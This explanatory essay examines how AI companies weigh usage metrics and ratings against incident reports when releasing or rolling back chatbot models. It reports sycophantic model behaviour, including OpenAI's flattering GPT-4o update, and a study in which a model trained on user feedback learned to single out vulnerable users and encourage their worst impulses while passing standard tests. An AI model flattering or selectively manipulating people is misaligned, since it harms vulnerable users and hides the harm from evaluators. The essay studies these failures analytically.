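# How AI companies weigh usage data against incident reports when releasing or rolling back a model

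## The decision to widen, hold or roll back a release

AI companies keep changing the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini after the public has started using them. With each change, the company must decide whether to give the new version to more people, keep it with its current users, or withdraw it. Within days, the company has figures on how much people use and like the new version, covering everyone who has it, but evidence that the version has hurt somebody arrives slowly, one case at a time, and often from outside the company.

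### How a company changes a model already in use

Developers spend months training a base model on a mass of text. Most updates leave the base model alone and repeat only post-training, the shorter stage that follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes this stage. Engineers first train the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals track whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate, so two changes that each looked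 harmless can do damage together.

Companies usually keep a product's name when they update the model. GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model from May 2024, went through five major updates in its first year. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (a system card is a company's report on a model's safety testing) compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, dated 15 August and 3 October 2025. On test prompts about self-harm intent, OpenAI scored the earlier version at 0.874 and the later one at 0.933, where 1 would mean that no answer broke its rules. On extremism, the score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The prompts do not represent average traffic, but updates typically change many behaviours at once, improving some and worsening others.

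A company can also act more quickly by rewriting the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that begins every conversation and that the user does not normally see. It can do this overnight without retraining the model.

### What the company can do at each point

Companies commonly release an update through a staged rollout, giving the new version to a small group of users and then to larger groups, with a decision at each stage. If the evidence looks good, the company widens the release. If the evidence is unclear, the company can hold, keeping the new version at its current reach while it gathers more. A company can also hold a model before any outside user gets it. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

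A company can also restrict a release, which is a step between holding it and rolling it back. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups restrictions by whether they limit who may use the model, how often, with which features, or for which purposes. The paper is about catastrophic risks, but the same tools work for ordinary ones. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and people then use the model to run automated cyberattacks and a campaign to destabilize a government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and keeps the model running.

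A rollback withdraws the new version and returns users to an earlier one. Full withdrawal removes the model without restoring an earlier version. Both get harder as a release widens, because people and businesses come to depend on what the new version does. Both also require the company to still control access to the model. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues consider restrictions on access largely unenforceable.

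### The review before release: OpenAI in May 2025

Companies also review an update before most users get it. OpenAI described its own review, as of May 2025, under four headings.

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score the candidate on fixed sets of questions, without users, in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It treated these scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model. Expert testers, who are employees or contractors, also tried the model by hand before release and reported their judgment of its behavior, in an exercise OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". OpenAI used safety evaluations to check whether the model met its safety bar. For the most capable models, these included tests for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults. Finally, OpenAI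 ran a small A/B test, which gave randomly chosen users the new version and compared them with users of the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use.

Of these, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a failure could stop the launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. It used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress from model to model than to stop a release. The deployment process had no dedicated test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. So if a model treated a well-meaning user badly, the people making the final decision had to judge whether that was serious enough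 to stop a launch. In April 2025 they released a sycophantic update of GPT-4o despite the unease of some expert testers, and began rolling it back three days later.

The list of concerns that can block a release has since grown. In the same post-mortem, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even where the only evidence was qualitative. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests in October 2025. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that a high level of deception was one stated reason for holding GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas sixteen months earlier OpenAI would mainly have used a poor deception result to track progress.

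### Three kinds of evidence

Once some users have the new version, the company can draw on three kinds of evidence about it. Engagement telemetry is automatically recorded data on how much people use a product, such as daily active users, time spent, and the return rate (the share of users who come back the next day or week). A user rating is an explicit judgment, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. An incident report records harm that a system caused or may have caused.

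| | Engagement telemetry | User ratings | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to days | Moments after an answer; enough for a comparison within days | Often weeks or months |
| Volume | Every user and session | Only the answers that people choose to rate | Single cases, unless the company searches for more |
| What it averages over | All users of a version | The people who rate, at the moment they rate | Nothing, until someone counts how many people could have been harmed |
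| Who produces it | The company's software | Users | Users, employees, automated detectors, journalists, courts, regulators |

OpenAI began using telemetry rather late. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, says the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. He says the move was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

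Users rate an answer right after receiving it, before anyone has acted on it, which limits ratings as a measure of quality even though they record a person's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for disempowerment potential, roughly the risk that an assistant weakens a person's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

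Incident reports depend heavily on what a company looks for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began to get emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. When its safety staff analyzed a sample of conversations, after August 2025, they found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. That figure is close to the incident rate statisticians would want, which is the number of incidents divided by the number of users, conversations or queries among which they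 could have occurred. But it counts people with possible signs of illness, without showing how many of them the chatbot had made worse.

### How an average can improve while a few people come to harm

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, who open it three days a week on average. An update makes it warmer and more likely to agree with them. 99.9 percent of users find this mildly pleasant and now open it 3.1 days a week. The other 0.1 percent, or 100,000 people, are prone to delusions. The new version agrees with their delusions too, and they start using it every day. Over two months, 1,000 of them have a breakdown that the old version would not have caused.

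Suppose the company first tests the update for one week on 1 percent of its users, a group of one million that includes about 1,000 vulnerable people. Average use in the group rises from 3 days to about 3.104, and the vulnerable users account for 0.004 of that rise. If all of them had quit in distress, the average would still have risen to about 3.097. Ten of them would break down over two months, so roughly one would do so during the test week. If the company learns of one breakdown in ten, the chance of it receiving any report that week is about one in nine, and that assumes reports arrive at once. The people deciding whether to widen the release would most likely see a clear gain in usage and no incident reports.

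A company can partly protect itself with a guardrail metric, a measure that must not worsen beyond a set limit, however much the main measure improves. The company chooses this limit, called the non-inferiority margin, in advance. A guardrail covers only harms that someone has thought to measure. When a change is meant to improve safety, the guardrail can be user satisfaction. In 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context, which improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 percent on its default model. It then tested whether ordinary conversations had suffered and found no meaningful user preference either way.

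The chatbot in the invented case is equally agreeable to everyone, but training on user ratings can also produce a model that harms only some users, which is harder to spot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model played a therapist, and some gullible or overdependent patients rated it highly for encouraging their worst impulses. Even when only 2 percent of patients were like this, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained model often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers wrote the patients' traits into the descriptions, and real users are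 less clearly labeled, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often this happens in products. It is better evidence that a model can get good average ratings, and even good scores on standard tests, while seriously harming a small group.

### Who takes part, and what they stand to gain

Product managers, researchers, safety staff, lawyers and the chief executive typically all take part in the decision, and they are responsible for different results. Product managers are responsible for growth. In October 2025 Turley warned all of OpenAI's staff about competition and linked to a memo. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. A manager with a target like that sees the benefit of widening a popular update within weeks. Researchers have often spent months on a candidate and want its gains in coding or science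 to reach users. The people who judge a model's tone by hand (at OpenAI, a team named Model Behavior) may have a strong opinion but no measurement to compare with the A/B test results.

Safety staff take the blame for incidents that happen and get little credit for those they prevent. Lawyers appear less in published accounts, and they probably have reasons both to favor and to oppose a rollback, since it limits further harm but can look like an admission. They may also worry that a plaintiff will later ask to see a careful incident log. The chief executive answers to both investors and the public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a formal procedure for the most severe risks, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that company leadership can approve or reject.

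Competition puts pressure on every company making this decision. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that pulls a model as a precaution may lose ground to rivals that do not. A company also earns revenue soon after widening a release, while much of the harm from a bad update comes later and falls on people who have no say in the decision.

### What the public can know

Companies do not publish most of these decisions. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update, which it expected to be subtle, and that it had given too little information about the changes in its release notes. It described its safety testing in system cards for big new launches. Its formal policies concentrate on extreme dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.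 Policies of this kind do not record who objected to a proposed change in the chatbot's tone.

The record therefore relies on company post-mortems, leaks and court filings, and the people behind each have something at stake. A company writes a post-mortem when it is already under criticism. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Plaintiffs select the documents that help their case. Some details are known only because an employee chose to share them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update, for example, draws on a model designer's post on X and a Reddit Q&A with the head of Model Behavior.

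All of these sources are biased toward failures that people noticed. If a company quietly held an update because its testers disliked it, or if an update harmed people who never connected the harm with the chatbot, there is usually no published account. Nobody outside the companies can say how often usage figures outweigh incident reports in these decisions. Accounts of the same event can also disagree on simple points. On the same day, Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra and Ray wrote that the company would not release it.

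## Choosing usage measures and user ratings, and knowing what they miss

A company that runs an A/B test on a new version can easily compare usage figures and ratings because the software already collects them. These measures are informative, since people tend to abandon a product that does nothing for them. But harm can also raise them, and how easily it does so depends on which measure the company picks and how it computes it.

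### What the usage measures count

Daily active users are the accounts that use a product at least once on a given day. In an A/B test the groups have a fixed size, so the company compares the share of each group that was active on an average day. Product teams take this as a sign of how much the product has become part of people's routines. Each person counts once a day, whether they ask for one recipe or chat for hours, so very long use barely affects the figure. A harmful update can still raise it, as in the earlier example of the agreeable update that drew people prone to delusions into daily use. A user who stops after being harmed lowers the figure as much as one who stops out of boredom.

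The return rate covers only people who used the product the day or week before. Teams read it as a sign of satisfaction because coming back takes more effort than clicking a button. But the rate can rise because dissatisfied users leave. For example, a product might have 50 heavy users, 90 percent of whom return each week, and 50 light users, 30 percent of whom do, for an overall return rate of 60 percent. If a new version annoys half the light users so much that they leave for good, the return rate among the remaining 75 people is 70 percent, although the product has lost a quarter of its users. A company can avoid this error by dividing by everyone it assigned to the version, including those who left. It has no similar way to correct for why people return. Someone whose problem the chatbot solved may have no reason to come back, while someone who has come to need its reassurance does.

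Session length is the time between the first and last message of a visit, which ends after a set period of inactivity, often 30 minutes. xAI has used a related measure, "user active seconds". A long session can mean that someone finds the product absorbing or is doing more with it, which is how teams usually interpret it. It can also mean that someone is rephrasing a question the model keeps misunderstanding, or is unable to stop the conversation. Harmful use can inflate time more than any other usage measure, since one person can add hours to it every day.

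Counting messages instead of minutes can also distort comparisons between text and voice use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) chose minutes because people may put several questions into one typed message but ask a voice chatbot one thing at a time. A company that counted messages could mistake a switch between typing and speaking for a change in users' interest.

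### What the ratings count, and who leaves them

The thumbs-up rate is the number of thumbs-up divided by all ratings. It leaves out answers that nobody rated, which are usually the great majority, though companies seldom publish how large that majority is. The rate can therefore rise even when users are no more satisfied. Suppose 80 percent of users are satisfied with an answer, and 0.5 percent of satisfied users and 2 percent of dissatisfied users rate it. Per 100,000 answers, that gives 400 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, a rate of 50 percent. If an update then adds some warm praise, and satisfied users start rating 0.75 percent of the time while satisfaction stays the same, thumbs-up increase to 600 and the rate rises to 60 percent.

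The mix of people who rate also changes over time. *Who's in Charge?* drew on more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, and the share with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose over that year. The researchers could not explain the rise. One possibility is that as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people submit ratings to complain about them, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. Survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. Phang and colleagues got 4,076 responses to an optional pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. They were studying voice mode, which at first worked only on mobile devices, so many of the people they most wanted to hear from may never have seen the survey.

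A side-by-side comparison removes some of this noise. The user sees two answers to the same message, one from each version, and picks the better one, so neither version gets harder questions or a different set of users. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new version wins, often with ties counted as half, so that 50 percent means no difference. But a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, and the user can only judge how the answers read.

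*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar choice, but based on whole conversations instead of single answers. Five hundred people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that recorded only which chatbot people chose would miss this difference.

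### Whether people rate harmful answers well

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

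The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
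| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

So people gave higher ratings to the replies that left them more self-righteous. In their letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one. A low rating also doesn't show that a reply had little effect. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but it swayed their judgment just as much.

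The live chat is weaker evidence of harm than the imagined disputes. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the critical chatbot condemned their conduct regardless of what they had done, so some of them may have been right not to apologize. There was also no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the gap in ratings may come as much from disliking criticism as from liking flattery. Participants' intention to return was measured by questionnaire, and their answers may not predict what they do.

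Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personas: one told to put accuracy first, an ordinary one with no special instructions, one mildly sycophantic and one extremely sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one persona. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate persona lower than the ordinary one by 0.64 points for satisfaction, 0.78 for respect and 0.52 for trust. In a separate benchmark, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The accurate persona still ended up right on 81.9 percent of questions, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary one and 8.7 percent for the extremely sycophantic one.

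Yet participants' ratings of the ordinary persona and the extreme flatterer did not differ significantly on any of these measures. A company could have switched from the ordinary persona to the flatterer and lost most of the model's accuracy under pressure without seeing a change in its satisfaction scores. The number of exchanges would not have revealed the loss either, because it was similar for all four personas, though the study capped it at seven per topic. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and they could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone.

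The main evidence pointing the other way comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot favored whatever the user was already leaning toward, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected it to drive them apart. It also improved accuracy on questions with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version also did worse on commercial measures. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and they were somewhat less willing to use it again when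 that choice had real consequences for them, though this last result was only marginally significant.

These studies' findings are consistent if approval rises as a chatbot moves from blunt disagreement to the agreeableness of current models, then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation people like best. This explanation is a guess, since the three studies used different settings, namely quarrels, policy debates and economic choices. If it is right, a company that makes its chatbot more candid should expect lower ratings and should not treat the drop alone as proof of a worse product. It also could not count on users to give an overly agreeable version lower ratings. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well with A/B testers despite its sycophancy, though it also changed much else.

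All of these experiments used recruits. *Who's in Charge?* looks at real users, and separates conversations that could have led someone astray from those with signs that this had happened. When users had apparently adopted false beliefs, the thumbs-up rate was above the average for all rated conversations. When they had acted on the model's advice against their own values, or adopted its value judgments, the rate was well below average. In some of those conversations, users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm that users notice before the conversation ends, but miss it when users are pleased with false information. The data are observational, so they don't show how the same people would have rated a different answer.

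The study also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer and is then used to train a chatbot. The test used 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Its training had also covered honesty and harmlessness, which may explain why it did not favor disempowering answers as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest.

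### Heavy use and wellbeing

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers on the effects of heavy ChatGPT use. Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of existing voice mode users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The two groups gave similar survey answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

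Automated classifiers searched the conversations for emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support. Among some 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered any given classifier. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that an average over the whole platform may hide effects concentrated in so few people. They also could not tell whether the chatbot or something in these people's lives had drawn them in.

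Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a 28-day trial designed to identify causes. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished, and the 61 percent who did not may have differed from those who did.

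Because people were randomly assigned to each version of the chatbot, the differences in time spent are good evidence that design affects use. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56 and those with text 4.35. Letting people choose their topics also led to longer use than assigning them. The effects on wellbeing are harder to interpret. At equal time spent, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people with text. But the voices also affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time partly undoes the protection against confounding that random assignment provides. The advantage also faded among people who talked for longer.

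Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, from one minute a day to nearly 28. The best-known finding, that heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, is therefore a correlation. The analysis adjusted for how lonely or sociable people were at the start, but it cannot rule out other causes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have both talked to the chatbot more and felt worse. The link was also modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in how much people socialized, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall falls in loneliness and socializing might reflect the season.

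This evidence is too weak for a company to treat every extra minute of use as harmful, but strong enough that a rise in average time is ambiguous until someone checks which users account for it. The average rises by the same amount whether a hundred thousand people each add a minute or five hundred people each add more than three hours. A company can distinguish these cases with little extra work by also reporting the share of users above some daily limit.

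### What a returning user shows

OpenAI disputes that it measures the wrong thing. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the return rate to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

Frequent use can be a sign that a model helps people. Most people use chatbots for ordinary tasks and can easily switch to an alternative, so they would leave a tool that wasted their time. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot improved decisions, and people were less keen to use the more distorting version again. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which students had to use a wellbeing app twice a week. They used it on about three and a half days a week on average, and did better on positive emotions than the control group.

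But the argument applies to the average user, not to the small group for whom returning is a symptom of a problem. Cheng and colleagues found that the replies that most hardened people's positions were also the ones they most wanted to come back to. A rising return rate is therefore reasonable evidence that a coding assistant has improved, because users can see whether the code runs, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot people consult about their marriages has improved.

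### Measures that try to capture lasting value

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, including the thumbs ratings it used in training. It promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily but didn't define it. Such satisfaction could be measured in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

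Task success measures whether users got what they came for, such as working code or a correct answer. It can differ from satisfaction. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four personas, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between personas. Someone who saw only the ratings from the discussion study would have concluded that the accurate persona was the worst assistant. The emails were easy to revise and an AI model graded them, so the study may have missed real differences. A larger limitation of task success is that many conversations have no outcome anyone can grade, including those about grief, quarrels or strange beliefs, where user ratings are least reliable.

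With a delayed survey, a company questions people days or weeks later, after they have lived with the advice. The wellbeing app trial surveyed its participants at weeks 2, 4 and 6. It compared everyone who had been given the app, however little they used it, with the control group. This avoids the problem that heavy users may differ from light users to begin with. A chatbot company could run the same kind of trial with two versions of its chatbot. It would have to follow up with people who do not reply, since someone in a crisis is probably less likely to fill in a form.

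A regret question is a delayed survey question about whether users wish they had not had a conversation or had not acted on it. The evidence for using one is indirect, and consists mainly of the low ratings that Claude users gave after sending messages they wished they had not sent. The question would rarely identify people who still believe what the chatbot told them. In *Who's in Charge?*, most of the users who had acted on a false belief expressed no regret.

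The wording of a question strongly affects whether user ratings reveal sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people directly about sycophancy, and the average scores for highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations. Questions about uncritical agreement separated the chatbots far better than questions about how excited they sounded (2.17 against 0.46). In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, however, participants brought up objectivity about equally often whether their chatbot had flattered or criticized them. Asking whether an answer was fair may therefore miss sycophancy that asking whether the chatbot ever challenged the user might catch. The scale was tested on chatbots that differed sharply, and the change in a typical update would be subtler.

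A long-term holdout group is the most convincing check on any of these measures. The company keeps a random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one, then compares the two groups on delayed surveys, very heavy use and signs of distress. Phang and colleagues thought that even 28 days might be too short for changes in wellbeing to appear. None of the chatbot studies above used a long-term holdout, so the case for one rests on the general logic of randomization. Holdouts also leave some people without improvements, which is hard to defend if the new version fixes a known danger.

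A company also needs enough users to detect changes in rare harms. If the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania rose by one fifth, from 0.07 percent to 0.084 percent, a company would need about 615,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but a company with a million users in total could not run the test and would have to depend on incident reports for harms that rare.

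## Collecting incident reports and turning them into rates

Before an incident report can count for or against a release, someone has to find out what happened, how serious it was, which version of the model the person was using, and how many other people were using that version.

### From arrival to decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Incident reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or OpenAI's own reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff decide whether each report counts as a safety incident, how severe it is, and which teams need to know. Response teams then investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and contain the harm if necessary. Afterward, they work on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective. Staff also check whether a law or voluntary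 commitment requires OpenAI to tell an outside authority.

Suppose a woman tells a company's support desk that its chatbot persuaded her brother to stop taking his medication. Support staff would rate the report as severe because he could die. An investigator would find the conversation, note the model version and search for similar ones. If the search found 40 more, nearly all with a new version that only a tenth of users had, the company would have good reason to pause that version's rollout. If it found none, the company would still have to help the brother, but would know little about whether the new version was worse than the old one.

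The framework's section on incidents has no severity scale, no internal time limits and no rule for when an incident should halt a rollout. An outsider cannot tell whether the response team can stop a release or has to persuade the people running it. OpenAI also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, so a count based on one plan could miss cases logged under the other.

Google has published less about its procedure, but *AI Overviews*, its 2024 response to ridicule of the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results, describes how it handled one batch of reports. The company monitors user feedback and outside reports, and removes summaries that break its content policies. It also checked whether reports were real. According to Google, many of the screenshots people shared were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant or leaving dogs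 in cars. Only the company can check such screenshots against its own records.

Google also looked for patterns in the genuine errors instead of correcting queries one at a time. One summary had used a satirical article to answer a question about how many rocks to eat. Google responded by improving its detection of nonsensical questions and limiting its use of satire, two of more than a dozen technical changes. One report can reveal a fault like this, but a company needs rates to judge whether a new version is more dangerous than the old one.

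### Why raw counts mislead

Most harm never produces a report. Researchers have measured this for medicines, where doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects to a national or regional system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had looked intensively for side effects, so it was possible to estimate how many had gone unreported. The median share unreported was 94 percent. Even serious reactions usually went unreported. In general practice, the median was 80 percent for the more serious reactions, compared with 95 percent for all reactions, and in hospitals it was 95 percent for the serious ones.

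The company in the earlier invented example, which learned of one breakdown in ten, was therefore doing better than the typical drug-reporting system. But a company can't correct its count by applying the median, because the studies varied too much. In the middle half of them, between 82 and 98 percent of cases went unreported, so ten reports could mean anywhere from about 56 cases to 500. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites similarly wide differences for severe skin reactions. In Canada, only 4 percent of 674 cases of one life-threatening reaction reached the national program, whereas one Australian center reported 71.6 percent of its 81 severe cases.

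Chatbot companies may do better or worse than this. They can search stored conversations, while a drug maker has no record of what happens after a patient takes a pill. But the conversations rarely show whether someone later went to hospital, and relatives may not know that a chatbot was involved.

Counts can also be too high. The same case may arrive as a user's complaint, a newspaper article and a lawyer's letter, and a company that logs each one separately will count it three times. Publicity brings in more reports and can change how people use the product. Google says that before the screenshots spread, practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat. It also saw new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Mistakes on those searches are real, but ordinary users would hardly ever have seen them.

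When a harm is rare, an automated detector's false alarms can outnumber the real cases it catches. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users show signs of a crisis. A detector catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or 999 people. More than half of the flagged users are false alarms, and the company records a rate of 0.18 percent. If engineers halve the false alarms, the recorded rate drops to 0.13 percent, although the users are no better off. A company that released a new model in the same week could easily credit the model with the drop. To avoid this, it can run the old and new detectors on the same sample of conversations before switching.

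Suppose a company has 20 million people on a new version and 180 million on the old one. Over four weeks it receives 30 reports of serious harm involving the new version and 90 involving the old. After staff merge duplicates, 24 and 80 remain. The old version has more reports, but the new one has 1.2 per million users against 0.44, or 2.7 times the rate. This comparison is valid even if the company doesn't know how many cases go unreported, provided the share is the same for both versions. But if journalists have been writing about the new version, and its users report 10 percent of cases while users of the old version report 5 percent, the true ratio is 1.35.

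An A/B test makes incident reports easier to compare between versions because both groups of users should start out equally inclined to report, though the version itself can change that. A model that convinces people of false things may cause more harm while leaving fewer of them aware of it. Comparing sycophantic and candid versions by user complaints alone will therefore probably favor the sycophantic one. Searching both groups' conversations with the same detector avoids this bias.

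### What OpenAI's 2025 estimates measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users and the share of messages that showed each of three kinds of warning sign. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the shares of users into numbers of people.

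| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

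The weekly figure does not measure how long people's signs of psychosis or mania last. The total for the year is presumably somewhere between 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million, if they were different people each week. The two extremes call for different responses, because the low one would mean a fairly small group with a lasting problem and the high one a very large group with brief episodes.

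The rate also depends on who else uses the product. If ChatGPT gained 200 million casual users, none of whom showed signs of psychosis or mania, the share would fall from 0.07 to 0.056 percent with the same number of people affected. The share of messages is even easier to dilute, since it would halve if programmers doubled the total number of messages by asking more coding questions. But it does give more weight to a person with hundreds of worrying messages than to a person with one, which a share of users does not.

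A narrower denominator would count only the people who might suffer this kind of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that mental health professionals thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. If that also holds for ChatGPT's users, and all of the 560,000 come from this group, then 0.5 to 1.4 percent of the group show signs in a given week, which is 7 to 20 times the published rate.

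None of these figures shows how many people ChatGPT made worse, so a company deciding on a release also needs to know how often each version answers such people badly. OpenAI estimated that its October update reduced undesirable answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5. This estimate is more useful for a release decision than the prevalence figures because it compares two versions. But the post doesn't give the starting rate. A 65 percent reduction could be a drop from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad answers.

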